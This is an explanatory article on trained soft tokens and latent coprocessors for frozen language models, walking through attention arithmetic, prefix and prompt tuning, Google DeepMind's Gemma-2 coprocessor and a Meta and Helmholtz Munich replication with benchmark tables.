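# Trained soft tokens for frozen language models: changing behaviour without changing the weights

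## Frozen models, the key-value cache and soft tokens

A soft token is a trained vector that goes into a language model's input where a word's vector normally would, but doesn't correspond to any word. Developers use soft tokens to change a model's behaviour without changing its weights, the numbers that pretraining produced. A few soft tokens can adapt a general model to one task, replace a long document in the input, or turn on a behaviour for a single request. The results of the extra training are stored outside the model, in a file or a separate network, so an operator can load, swap or omit them.

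The base model is the existing model that a developer builds on. A module is whatever the developer trains and stores separately from it, from a few vectors to a whole second network. The base model is frozen if its weights are not updated while the module trains. Developers first became interested in this arrangement because it saves storage. Fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the weights, produces a complete new copy of the model for every task. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) proposed keeping one shared copy and a small file per task instead. But because a module changes behaviour without changing the base model's weights, knowing those weights is not enough to know how the model will behave. Written prompts have this effect too, but they are easier to inspect than a module because anyone can read them.

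### From text to a cache of keys and values

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding table maps each token to a vector called its embedding, which contains thousands of numbers in large models. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind most current models, each layer has an attention part, which mixes information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for each possible next token.

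Attention is the part that matters here. Three weight matrices turn the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value. To compute the output at one position, the layer multiplies that position's query with the key of every position up to and including it, and divides by a constant. This gives one score per position. The layer then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, an operation known as softmax, so that the scores become shares that add up to 1. The output is the average of the values, weighted by those shares:

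output = (sum of e^score × value) / (sum of e^score)

A layer runs several of these computations side by side, each with its own matrices, and each one is an attention head.

Each position depends only on itself and earlier positions, so a new token does not change the keys and values of earlier ones. The model can compute these once and store them in the key-value cache, or cache for short. It fills the cache for the whole prompt, then generates the answer token by token, adding one entry per layer and head each time, so the cache grows with the text. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) puts the memory that LLaMA 70B needs for a single question over 128,000 tokens at 84 GB.

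The cache is also the only way earlier context reaches later tokens, and the formula above treats all its entries alike. A key and value that don't come from any text enter the same sum as the rest.

### Training a vector through frozen weights

Soft tokens can be trained while the model's weights stay fixed. Training reduces a loss, a measure of how far the output is from the wanted one. Backpropagation computes the gradient, which describes how the loss would change if each number in the calculation changed slightly. The developer can then choose which of those numbers to update.

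A small example shows how training can change an added input while the model's weight stays frozen. Suppose the weight is 3 and the model multiplies it by an added number p. With p = 1, the output is 3. If the wanted output is 6 and the loss is the squared error, the gradient for p is 2 × (3 − 6) × 3 = −18. The last factor is the frozen weight, which is used to compute the gradient but is not updated. One gradient descent step with a learning rate of 0.05 changes p to 1.9 and the output to 5.7.

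Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, did the same thing with a full-sized model. They placed a trainable block P in front of the input X, ran the model on both, and adjusted only P to make the right answer more probable. The error signal must still travel back through the network, so training a soft token takes far more computation than its size suggests, and it requires access to the weights. Li and Liang found that training was unstable when they updated their vectors directly, so they generated the vectors from a smaller matrix through a feed-forward network, which they discarded after training. Lester et al. got better results when they started from the embeddings of real words than from random numbers, although the difference disappeared in their largest model.

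### Where the vectors go, and who writes them

Injection means placing soft tokens in the model's input or directly in its cache. In the input, the soft tokens sit among the embeddings of ordinary words, and the base model uses its own matrices to compute keys and values from them at each layer. This takes less storage than placing them in the cache. Lester and colleagues needed to store 20,480 numbers for a prompt of five soft tokens, compared with 11 billion for a fine-tuned copy of the same model.

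Injection into the cache skips that computation. The developer trains the keys and values directly, separately for every layer, and the base model uses them as if it had produced them. Such a module takes up as much cache as a text with the same number of tokens. Eyuboglu and colleagues point out that existing server software is well suited to these modules because it already manages a separate cache for each user.

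Writing keys and values directly into the cache can do strictly more than adding soft tokens at the input. The model computes keys and values from any input embedding, and writing those into the cache would have the same effect, but many sets of keys and values correspond to no embedding. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi therefore rank written prompts as less expressive than soft tokens at the input, and those as less expressive than trained vectors at every layer. Li and Liang saw a matching difference when they had GPT-2 turn tables of restaurant data into sentences. Vectors at every layer scored 69.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference texts, while ten soft tokens at the input scored 62.2 and a single one 48.1. It is less clear how much of this gap remains in larger models. Lester's group trained soft tokens only at the input of an 11-billion-parameter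 model and matched full fine-tuning on a set of language-understanding tasks, but their tasks and model family were different from Li and Liang's.

The position of the trained entries also matters. When Li and Liang moved ten trained entries from the front of the sequence to between the input and the answer, the score fell from 69.7 to 67.2. Their explanation is that entries at the front can influence how the model processes the input, while entries after the input can influence only the answer.

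Modules differ in where they inject their vectors and also in whether those vectors depend on the input. A fixed soft token is saved to a file after training and stays the same whatever the user types. Other modules produce new soft tokens, called latents, for each input. *Deliberation in Latent Space via Differentiable Cache Augmentation* (Liu, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2024) does this with a coprocessor, a second network that reads the base model's cache and produces the latents. Someone examining a module can read fixed soft tokens directly from its file, but has to run the module's network on an input to obtain latents, because the file stores only the network.

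In 2021, Li and Liang introduced prefix tuning, which trains vectors at every layer, and Lester and colleagues simplified it to prompt tuning, which trains embeddings only at the input. Mu, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, barred a model's later tokens from attending to the prompt, so that its content had to pass through a few gist tokens placed after it. The resulting cache entries were up to 26 times shorter than the prompt, and the model could produce them for prompts not seen in training. Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Think before you speak*, appended copies of one learned pause token to the input to give the model more computation before it answered. A model with a billion parameters improved on eight of nine tasks when the pauses were used in both pretraining and fine-tuning, but gains were fewer and smaller when they were used only in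 fine-tuning. Both the gist-token and pause-token studies also trained the base model's weights. Prefix tuning lost ground to LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small low-rank matrices added to its weights. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, trace prefix tuning's weakness in large models to a trade-off inside the attention head that can be reproduced with simple arithmetic.

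### What one added entry does to an attention head

Take one head at one position. Call its old output o, and let T be the sum of e^score over the entries already in the cache. By the attention formula, the weighted sum of the old values is T × o. Now add an entry with score s and value v. The upper part of the fraction becomes T × o + e^s × v, and the lower part T + e^s. Write a for the share of attention that the new entry receives, so that a = e^s / (T + e^s) and 1 − a = T / (T + e^s). Then:

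new output = (1 − a) × old output + a × added value

Petrov and colleagues derive this result for a single entry. *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2021) had already given the form for any number of entries, where a is the entries' combined share and the added value is their weighted average.

Suppose the cache holds two entries, both with score 0, and their values are 1 and 3. Each has e^0 = 1, so each gets half the attention and the output is 2. Now add an entry with score ln 2 and value 10. Its e^score is 2 and the total is now 4, so its share of the attention, a, is one half. The new output is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6. The two old entries still have equal shares, now a quarter each. An added entry scales down the old entries' shares without changing the proportions among them, which limits what a fixed prefix can make a model do.

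The share a depends on the query as well as the soft token, because the query affects the score. At another position the same entry might score −5, which would raise the output only from 2 to about 2.03. The share also depends on the length of the text, which is the trade-off that Wang's group describes. Suppose the cache holds 200 entries with score 0 and an average value of 2. The added entry with score ln 2 now gets about one percent of the attention, and the output is 2.08 instead of 6. Training could raise the score to ln 200 and restore the half share. In the short text, however, that higher score would give the entry 99 percent of the attention and raise the output to 9.92, leaving the user's text with almost no influence.

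Deleting the entry gives exactly 2 again, since the rest of the sum is unchanged. This is the simplest argument for calling soft tokens reversible, and it holds for a single head whose other entries are untouched. In a running model, however, the soft token influences every later token at the first layer, so the keys and values of those tokens differ from the second layer upward. Li and Liang observe that a prefix affects all activations to its right. To restore the old cache after removing a soft token halfway through a conversation, an operator therefore also has to delete the later entries and have the model recompute them from the text. Any text the model wrote while the soft token was in the cache stays as it is.

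### Prompts, steering vectors and weight changes

Soft tokens are one of several ways to alter a model's behaviour. These methods differ mainly in what they change and where.

| Method | What it changes | Where the change sits | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | The text in the context | In readable text | Leave out the text |
| Soft tokens | Entries in the cache, directly or by way of the input | In a file of vectors, or a network that writes them | Leave out the module and start from a clean cache |
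| Activation steering | The vectors passing through a layer | In a vector, with a layer and a strength | Stop adding the vector |
| LoRA | The effect of selected weight matrices | In small matrices, kept apart or merged into the weights | Unload or subtract the matrices |
| Full fine-tuning | Potentially every weight | In a complete new set of weights | Return to the old set |

Basic activation steering needs no gradient training. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) runs the model on two contrasting prompts, subtracts one prompt's activations (the vectors inside the model) from the other's at one layer, scales the difference, and adds it to that layer's input in later runs. The model's parameters don't change, which *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists as an advantage of the method. Steering adds its vector directly, whereas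 a soft token's influence depends on how much attention it receives relative to everything else in the cache.

LoRA is the closest alternative to soft tokens, and it is also reversible. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze the pretrained weights too. They add to a weight matrix W the product BA of two thin matrices, and train only B and A. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, this cut the file for one task from 350 GB to 35 MB. The operator can keep BA separate or merge it into W so that the model runs no slower, and *BaLoRA* (2026) describes merging as still the normal practice. Subtracting BA then recovers W. Even full fine-tuning is reversible for anyone who has kept the old weights. Soft tokens are therefore distinctive mainly because they can be added or removed with each request. Li and Liang could process different users' prefixes in one batch on the same model, whereas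 Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult once LoRA matrices are merged into the weights. Soft tokens are also less powerful in some respects, according to Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), who argue in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* that only changes to the weights can overcome some limits of prompting.

### Modularity, reversibility and oversight

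Modularity is the degree to which people can train, add, combine and replace modules independently. Li and Liang described a system in which each user has a private prefix, and the operator adds or deletes users by adding or deleting prefixes. This covers everything except composition, the use of several separately trained modules at once. In the earlier example of a head with output 2, adding an entry with value 10 raises the output to 6. Adding instead an entry with the same score and value 4 would raise it to 3. If both are added, each gets a third of the attention and the output is 5.33, which neither training run aimed for. Only an experiment can show whether the combined behaviour is still useful, so it is worth asking whether a module's developers tested it with others that were not present during its training.

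Reversibility is the degree to which removing a module restores the earlier behaviour. If the base model is frozen and the cache is fresh, removing the module restores that behaviour by design, so demonstrating it proves little. It is more informative to check whether any stage of training changed the weights, whether cache entries computed under the module's influence remain after its removal, and whether the system saved text or acted on it while the module was in use.

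Oversight is the ability of people to know, test and correct what a model does. A frozen base model helps with testing, because a tester can run the same model with and without the module and attribute the difference to the module. The module itself is harder to interpret. *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of computation in continuous vectors, notes that single dimensions of such vectors have no straightforward meaning for a human reader. With latents, a test also covers only the vectors that its own inputs produced. Overseers must also know that a module is present. The weight file is bit-for-bit identical whether or not soft tokens are in use, so an inspector who checks only the weights cannot tell which module was running, or whether there was one.

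## Google DeepMind's coprocessor for Gemma-2 2B

Liu and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a coprocessor that generates new soft tokens for every prompt. They published the work in December 2024, and it appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in July 2025.

The work started from chain-of-thought prompting, which improves a model's answers by having it write out intermediate steps first. This takes time because the model produces one token after another. The coprocessor instead supplies extra computation as a batch of vectors. The experiments used Gemma-2 2B as the base model, which has 26 layers, about 2.6 billion parameters and embeddings of 2,304 numbers (*Gemma 2*, Gemma Team, 2024). It is small and old by current standards, so its scores are useful here only for comparison with one another.

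### From the prompt to the latents and back

Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens and the coprocessor writes 64 latents. The base model first processes the prompt and fills its cache as usual. For each token, every layer stores a key and a value, each with 256 numbers, for each of four groups of attention heads. That makes 2,048 numbers per layer and 53,248 across all 26 layers.

The coprocessor runs next. It has the same architecture as the base and starts training as a copy of it, so its layers and heads match the base's and can use the cached keys and values directly. Its only other input is a row of 64 soft tokens. These are fixed after training, so all the coprocessor's information about the prompt comes from the cache. At each layer, each of the 64 positions attends to the base's 100 cached entries and to the soft-token positions before it. After the last layer, each position holds a vector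 of 2,304 numbers, and those 64 vectors are the latents.

The base model then processes the latents as if they were the embeddings of 64 more words. It computes their keys and values with its own matrices and adds these to the cache, which now covers 164 positions. It generates the answer in the usual way, starting at the position of the last latent. Liu and colleagues call this augmenting the cache, but the latents enter at the input, so the coprocessor can't write keys and values directly, though it reads them from every layer. *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs* (Coda-Forno, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) makes this use of the input explicit in a replication with smaller models.

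The coprocessor produces all the latents in a single pass, whereas a written chain of thought is produced one token at a time. A model that writes 64 tokens of reasoning runs its 26 layers 64 times in succession, and each run can build on the token before. The latents go through the coprocessor's 26 layers once, in parallel, and then through the base model's layers. Going from 8 latents to 64 therefore adds parallel computation but no sequential steps.

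### What the training rewards

The coprocessor's training has one objective:

max E[log p(y | x, z)]

Here x is the text so far, y is the text that follows, and z is the set of latents that the coprocessor computes from the cache of x. The probability p is given by the base, and E is the average over the training texts. If better latents raise the probability of the correct next word from 0.20 to 0.25, its logarithm rises from −1.61 to −1.39. The objective favours any latents that make ordinary text easier for the base to predict, and has no separate term for reasoning or correct solutions to problems. The text came from the same mixture of web documents, code and scientific articles that Google DeepMind had used to pretrain Gemma-2 2B.

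Backpropagation starts from the prediction error, passes through the base's frozen layers to the latents, and continues through the coprocessor. Training updates all of the coprocessor's weights and the embeddings of its soft tokens, but not the base. The cache is computed from only the text and the frozen weights, so that step has no trainable parameters either.

This works because the latents are continuous. When a model writes a word, it picks one item from a vocabulary, and a tiny change in the numbers behind that choice usually leaves the word the same, so no useful gradient gets through. For this reason, developers often train written reasoning with reinforcement learning, letting the model make complete attempts and rewarding the good ones. Liu and colleagues count not needing reinforcement learning as an advantage of their method.

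### Many insertion points in one text

Liu and colleagues chose many random insertion points in each text and trained on all of them together. Cutting each text once, into a beginning x and a continuation y, would be simplest, but a text of 2,048 tokens would then yield only one set of latents.

They illustrate the layout with the text "a b c d e f", two latents per insertion point and two tokens to predict after each. Suppose the random choice falls on the points after b and after d. The base then works on the original six tokens followed by two groups, b′ b″ c d and d′ d″ e f. The marked letters are latents, and the plain letters in the groups are copies of the text. An attention mask, which sets which positions can use which others, gives the following pattern:

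| Position | Can attend to | Should predict |
|---|---|---|
| Original a b c d e f | Earlier original tokens | – |
| b′ | a, b | – |
| b″ | a, b, b′ | c |
| Copy of c | a, b, b′, b″ | d |
| d′ | a, b, c, d | – |
| d″ | a, b, c, d, d′ | e |
| Copy of e | a, b, c, d, d′, d″ | f |

The copies are necessary because the original c can't attend to the latents b′ and b″, so the base has to process c a second time with attention to them. The mask also stops the first group's latents from attending to the original c, since they could otherwise give the base the word it is supposed to predict. The two groups can't attend to each other, so each set of latents is trained as if it were the only one in the text.

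The copies contain the real text rather than the base model's guesses, so all the predictions can run in parallel. In the experiments, the model was trained to predict 16 tokens after each insertion point, to make the latents useful for more than the next word. Liu and colleagues also tried 4, 8 and 32 tokens, using 16 latents. These scored 24.03, 24.11 and 23.73 percent on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, compared with 24.72 percent for 16 tokens. They chose 16 because it scored highest, although the gap between the highest and lowest scores is about 13 of the test's 1,319 problems. Training on more distant tokens improved predictions far ahead but often worsened predictions of the nearest tokens.

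Training ran for 100,000 steps, each on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, with 128 insertion points per sequence. That is about 210 billion tokens of text, roughly a tenth of the 2 trillion in the base's own pretraining data. The number of positions that the base has to process for each sequence follows from a formula that Coda-Forno and colleagues give:

text length + insertion points × (latents + tokens to predict)

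With 32 latents the total is 2,048 + 128 × (32 + 16) = 8,192, four times the length of the text. With 64 latents it is 12,288. The coprocessor must also process one soft token for every latent, or 4,096 per sequence with 32 latents. Liu and colleagues write that one forward pass handles everything. Coda-Forno's group could not work out how, because the latents depend on a cache that must already exist, and used three passes instead.

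### Better predictions, up to 32 tokens ahead

To measure the effect on ordinary text, Liu and colleagues inserted latents after every token of a private validation set and checked how well the base model predicted the tokens that followed. With 64 latents, perplexity fell by 3.94 percent on the next token, 2.61 percent on the eighth, 1.88 percent on the sixteenth and 1.20 percent on the thirty-second. With eight latents, it fell by 1.53 percent on the next token and 0.55 percent on the thirty-second. The benefit at the thirty-second token is more interesting because training had rewarded predictions only up to the sixteenth.

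The change is small in absolute terms. The base model alone had a perplexity of 10.96 on the next token, and Liu and colleagues report 10.60 with 32 latents, which corresponds to the typical probability of the correct token rising from 9.1 to 9.4 percent. Elsewhere they give the 32-latent perplexity as 10.69. This is probably a slip, because the 3.28 percent reduction they list for 32 latents fits 10.60, whereas 10.69 fits their reduction for 16 latents.

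### Results on public benchmarks

The benchmark scores changed more than the perplexity did. Liu and colleagues ran 17 public benchmarks, calling the coprocessor once at the end of each prompt, and did not train it for any particular benchmark. With 64 latents, all 17 scores rose, by a median of about two points. The table shows a selection of the scores, in percent correct.

| Benchmark | Content | Base alone | 16 latents | 64 latents |
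|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems | 21.38 | 24.72 | 31.43 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions from many subjects | 52.00 | 52.34 | 56.70 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science questions | 50.26 | 53.24 | 54.44 |
| HumanEval | Programming tasks | 19.51 | 20.73 | 22.56 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 16.50 | 17.00 | 18.56 |
| AGIEval | Questions from exams for people | 31.71 | 31.32 | 33.85 |
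| PIQA | Everyday physical knowledge | 78.18 | 78.94 | 79.00 |
| BBH | Mixed tasks, many needing several steps | 42.22 | 42.53 | 42.64 |
| SIQA | Social situations | 51.79 | 51.74 | 52.00 |

The ten-point gain on GSM8K stands out. It amounts to about 130 more solved problems, and chance alone would move a score like this by only a point or so. The gain on HumanEval, by contrast, is five tasks out of 164. Liu and colleagues write that the method helps most on tasks that need reasoning, which fits GSM8K but not BBH, where 64 latents added less than half a point. With only four latents, five of the 17 scores fell, and MBPP, another programming test, lost 1.40 points.

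Some of the smaller gains may have little to do with reasoning. The Gemma Team tested Gemma-2 2B on MMLU with 12 combinations of prompt format and scoring method, and its score varied with a standard deviation of 2.1 points. They also report 24.3 percent on GSM8K with five worked examples in the prompt, about three points more than Liu and colleagues measured for the same model with eight. The way a question is put to this model can therefore change its score as much as 16 latents do. A trained vector that only steered the base model towards a suitable answer format could produce a gain of that size.

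*INTACT* (Tire, Tejaswi and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system in which this clearly happened. A trained encoder of 107 million parameters writes 16 latents for a frozen model, which then works through the problem in text. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, GSM8K accuracy rose from 72.3 to 83.6 percent. But the frozen model had often kept writing after giving its answer, and wrapping the question in the model's own chat format was enough to raise accuracy to 78.4 percent. More than half of the apparent gain was therefore available without any latents. Liu and colleagues report no comparable check for Gemma. Formatting alone seems unlikely to explain Gemma's ten-point gain on GSM8K, but it could well explain gains of one or two points on other benchmarks.

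Google DeepMind trained the coprocessor on 210 billion tokens but compared it with the original model, which had no further training. Coda-Forno and colleagues gave their baseline the same amount of extra text, and their results were much less favourable to the coprocessor.

### Which parts of the design matter

Liu and colleagues compared the coprocessor with two simpler methods and with several versions of itself. Every method in this table that uses latents or pause tokens uses 32.

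| Method | GSM8K, percent correct | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Base alone | 21.38 | 10.96 |
| Pause tokens | 22.37 | 11.63 |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | 23.20 | – |
| Coprocessor reading only the last layer | 23.20 | 10.81 |
| Coprocessor trained with LoRA, rank 64 | 23.35 | – |
| Coprocessor trained with LoRA, rank 128 | 24.03 | – |
| Coprocessor trained from random weights | 25.78 | – |
| Coprocessor trained in full from a copy of the base | 26.76 | 10.60 or 10.69 |

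Pause tokens are the closest comparison for testing the central idea, because they occupy the same input positions but are the same for every prompt. Liu and colleagues trained them on the same data and conclude that the coprocessor does better because its latents depend on the context. That is plausible, but the two methods also differ in other ways. If the base stayed frozen in both cases, 32 pause tokens contain at most 73,728 trained parameters, while the coprocessor has 2.6 billion. Pause tokens also tend to do badly when they are introduced late in training. When Goyal and colleagues added them only in fine-tuning, GSM8K accuracy fell.

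The pause tokens made perplexity worse than having no extra tokens. A likely reason is that the base predicts the next word from the last position in the input, which normally holds the latest word of the text. With pause tokens, that position holds a vector that is the same in every text, so the frozen base has to recover everything about the latest word through attention. A latent takes up the same position, but the coprocessor computes it from the cache, so it can contain the information the base needs.

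Tire and colleagues tested more cleanly whether the latents have to depend on the input. They replaced their encoder's output with 16 trained vectors shared by all questions, kept the training objective, and used a frozen Llama model with 3 billion parameters. On science questions, the model alone scored 57.4 percent, the model with shared vectors 64.6, and the model with the encoder 73.6. On common-sense questions, the scores were 42.6, 48.5 and 61.6, and in mathematics they were 68.8, 70.9 and 71.1. In another experiment, they gave the 8-billion-parameter model latents written for a different question, and its GSM8K accuracy dropped from 84.4 to 70.9 percent, slightly below the model on its own. So latents carry information about the particular question, at least in Tire and colleagues' system, but a fixed prefix can capture a good part of the benefit, and in mathematics nearly all of it.

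Zero-shot chain of thought means adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. With 16 latents, Gemma with the coprocessor solved 20 more GSM8K problems than it did with this prompt, a difference close to what chance could produce. With 32 latents, it solved 47 more. The prompt is a fairly weak baseline, since this version of Gemma-2 2B wasn't trained to follow instructions. Chain of thought also produces text that a person can check, unlike latents. Liu and colleagues argue that their method should be more efficient because the latents come from one pass, but they report accuracy and perplexity, not running time. Tire's group did time their much smaller encoder. Producing the latents took 128 milliseconds per problem, but the total time still fell from 4,180 to 3,386 milliseconds because the answers got shorter.

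Surprisingly, the coprocessor did worse when trained with LoRA than when trained from random weights, even though LoRA starts from the pretrained weights. LoRA of rank 128 achieved about half of the full coprocessor's gain, and training from random weights achieved about four fifths. With 64 latents, the randomly initialised coprocessor beat the full coprocessor on six of the 16 benchmarks for which Liu and colleagues give both results. Having a large number of trainable weights seems to matter most. This weakens one of the original reasons for keeping the base frozen, which was to save storage, because a full coprocessor is as large as a fine-tuned copy of the model. An operator also has to run it alongside the base.

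The coprocessor's gain on GSM8K fell by two thirds when Liu and colleagues gave it only the base model's last-layer vectors instead of the cache. They suggest that the cache is a richer source because it holds information from every layer. Its size supports this, since it has 53,248 numbers per token and a last-layer vector has 2,304. But Tire's encoder reads only last-layer vectors, and it improved all four models tested. It was first trained to reproduce the effect of written solution steps and then rewarded for correct answers, so a more specific training signal may make up for a poorer input.

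### Does freezing the base prevent overfitting?

All the results so far come from a coprocessor trained on general text. Liu and colleagues also adapted their system to mathematics, using the training problems of GSM8K and MATH. They applied LoRA of rank 128 to the base model in one version and to the coprocessor, with the base frozen, in the other. The version with the frozen base did substantially better on the GSM8K test.

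Their explanation is overfitting, where a model learns peculiarities of its training examples that don't carry over to new ones. The two training sets are small, and changes to the base can damage general abilities it acquired in pretraining. With the base frozen, the new training can influence the answers only through the latents. The result supports this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the system with the coprocessor was already ahead before the adaptation started and has twice as many weights. A more direct test would compare each version's scores on its training problems with its scores on new ones, since overfitting shows up as a gap between the two.

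The experiments in *INTACT* offer better evidence, and they suggest that the benefit of freezing depends on the model and the data. Fine-tuning the 3-billion-parameter Llama on solutions written as terse calculations lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 75.8 to 71.5 percent, and its average on three other sets of word problems from 66.5 to 62.1. Training the encoder on the same kind of data with the model frozen raised the two figures to 79.3 and 68.8, so freezing protected abilities that fine-tuning damaged. But fine-tuning on solutions in full sentences gave 82.9 and 70.5, better than the encoder. And for the smallest Llama, with 1 billion parameters, fine-tuning on the terse calculations reached 61.6 percent on GSM8K, compared with 48.7 for the encoder. A frozen base seems to be most useful when the model is already good at the task and the new data are a poor match for how it works. A weak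 model has less ability for fine-tuning to damage, and keeping it frozen limits how much it can improve.

The results were similar when Tire and colleagues trained both an encoder and a fine-tuned model on a mixture of mathematics, science and code. The fine-tuned model scored 2.5 points higher in mathematics and 1 point higher in science than the frozen model with its encoder. On common-sense questions, which were not in the mixture, the frozen model with its encoder scored 6.2 points higher.

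### The base without its coprocessor

Liu and colleagues stress that the base model still works normally when the coprocessor is inactive. Because the base is frozen, the system without latents in its cache is simply Gemma-2 2B, and its scores are the "base alone" scores above. The base can therefore stay in service if the coprocessor fails. As with any soft token, normal behaviour is guaranteed only if the cache has never contained latents.

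The base model doesn't need the coprocessor, but the coprocessor was trained to read the cache of one particular model and write vectors for that model. If a developer later fine-tunes the base or replaces it with a newer version, the same text will produce different keys and values, which the coprocessor wasn't trained to handle. Tire and colleagues trained a separate encoder for each of their four base models.

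Liu and colleagues add that an operator could skip the coprocessor whenever a cache doesn't need extra computation. They don't propose a way to tell which caches those are, and in their benchmark tests the coprocessor ran on every prompt.

### Working in the background, and working together

Liu and colleagues also suggest that the coprocessor could run asynchronously, computing latents while the base keeps writing, because the base is frozen and the latents' benefit lasts for many tokens. They did not test this, and their training doesn't quite match asynchronous use. In the layout above, the latents b′ and b″ always come directly after b, and the base processes c and d with the latents already in place. In asynchronous use, the base would have written c and d by the time b′ and b″ were ready. The operator could add the latents after d, where they would be two tokens out of date, or insert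 them after b, but the keys and values for c and d would still have been computed without them. The lower perplexity at 32 tokens shows how quickly the latents' value declines with distance, but not whether either option would work, because the latents in that measurement were present from the first token.

Other researchers have since built systems that do part of this without a coprocessor. *Asynchronous Reasoning* (2025) describes how a single model can think and write at the same time. The model's cache has separate blocks for the input, the thoughts and the answer, and the method needs no training. In *Sleep-time Compute* (2025), a model works on a document before the user asks anything, and the result can be reused for several questions about it. A coprocessor could in principle do this too, since it needs only a cache and not a question, but the latents in Liu's benchmark tests always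 came after the complete prompt.

Finally, Liu and colleagues propose using many modular coprocessors with one base, which they leave to future work. This would be full composition, with separate modules for subjects such as mathematics and law writing into the same cache. Their experiments don't show how well this would work. They trained one coprocessor, and the attention mask kept each set of latents from attending to any other, so the base never had to make predictions while attending to two sets. The base would also have to attend to several sets if an operator called a single coprocessor repeatedly during a long answer. Liu and colleagues describe such repeated calls as part of the system's normal operation, but on the benchmarks they called the coprocessor only once per prompt.

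## A Meta and Helmholtz Munich test of the coprocessor against stricter controls

In 2025, Coda-Forno and colleagues at Meta, Helmholtz Munich and the Technical University of Munich rebuilt Google DeepMind's system with smaller models and gave the competing systems the same extra text. They wanted to know whether latent reasoning benefits from a separate network or whether one network can do the same work by itself. They found that one network mostly could. Their best system had two networks, but its base was no longer frozen.

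### Two variants and two controls

The base models were GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and Qwen-3 0.6B, with about 600 million. Coda-Forno's group chose these models, both tiny by current standards, so that every run would finish within three days on eight A100 processors. The GPT-2 runs used 40 billion tokens of educational web pages, and the Qwen runs used 8 billion. The coprocessor produced 16 latents at each insertion point and learned to improve the prediction of the next 16 tokens.

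Each training step took three passes. The base model processed the text and filled its cache, the coprocessor read the cache and wrote the latents for all insertion points, and the base model then processed the latents together with the tokens to predict. Coda-Forno's group couldn't reconstruct the single pass used by Liu and colleagues, whose code isn't public, and also worried that it might let one network do the work of both the base model and the coprocessor. Using three passes prevents this but takes about three times as long.

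After reproducing the original design, Coda-Forno's group built two variants of it. The cache variant keeps the base frozen but injects the latents into the cache instead of the input. Each layer of the coprocessor computes keys and values for its 16 soft tokens and adds them to the base's cache at the same layer. In the original design, the latents enter below the first layer, and the frozen base has to process them with weights that weren't trained on such vectors. The group predicted that direct access to every layer would work better. The joint variant injects the latents at the input, as in the original design, but trains the base along with the coprocessor so that the base can learn to use them.

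Two other controls had no coprocessor. In one, the base continued pretraining on the same text. In the other, called the single network here, the base continued pretraining with 16 trainable soft tokens attached. These tokens are the same for every input, so the network itself has to do whatever a coprocessor would have done.

The table gives average scores, in percent correct, on five multiple-choice benchmarks of common sense and school science.

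| System | Base frozen? | Weights trained (GPT-2) | GPT-2 average | Qwen average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | Yes | 124 million | 44.8 | 42.8 |
| Cache variant | Yes | 124 million | 46.3 | 47.2 |
| Joint variant | No | 248 million | 48.5 | 49.4 |
| Continued pretraining | No | 124 million | 47.5 | 40.7 |
| Single network | No | 124 million | 48.1 | 40.7 |

### What the extra text explains

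The replication reproduced Google DeepMind's basic finding. Compared with the unmodified base model, the original design lowered perplexity by about 2 points for GPT-2 and 2.5 for Qwen, and it raised GPT-2's benchmark average by 2 points. But continued pretraining brought perplexity about 1.5 points lower still, and on GPT-2 it also scored 2.7 points higher on the benchmarks. For GPT-2, then, training the model itself on 40 billion tokens would have worked better than training a coprocessor.

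The Qwen results are harder to interpret. Both frozen designs beat both controls, the cache variant by 6.5 points. But Coda-Forno's group report that continued pretraining made Qwen worse at these benchmarks. They attribute this to Qwen's extensive earlier post-training, which makes it fragile when the data change. A frozen base can't lose abilities this way, so the frozen designs may be ahead largely because the controls got worse. The original design lowered Qwen's perplexity without improving its benchmark scores over the unmodified model.

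Coda-Forno's group conclude that the single network equals or beats the cache variant. This holds for perplexity in both model families and for the GPT-2 benchmarks, but not for the Qwen benchmarks. The joint variant had the best benchmark average in both families, though on GPT-2 it led the single network by only 0.4 points with twice as many weights. The group also trained a single GPT-2-style network of 254 million parameters, about the size of the two GPT-2 networks together. This network reached a lower perplexity than the joint variant.

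### GSM8K and ProsQA

The larger differences appeared when Coda-Forno's group trained the systems on two reasoning tasks, GSM8K and ProsQA. ProsQA is a set of logic puzzles in which the model follows a chain of statements about invented categories and picks one of two answers.

They borrowed the training procedure from Coconut, a method in which a single model feeds its last-layer vector back in as the next input instead of writing a word. Training begins with written solutions. At each of four stages, latents replace one more written step, and the model learns to produce the remaining text. The scores below are the percentage correct with 12 latents.

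| System | GPT-2, GSM8K | GPT-2, ProsQA | Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 16.5 | 52.6 | 22.4 | 81.0 |
| Cache variant | 12.0 | 54.1 | 24.0 | 79.0 |
| Joint variant | 31.5 | 99.0 | 38.6 | 99.5 |
| Single network | 26.5 | 97.7 | 38.5 | 99.5 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 97.0 | – | – |

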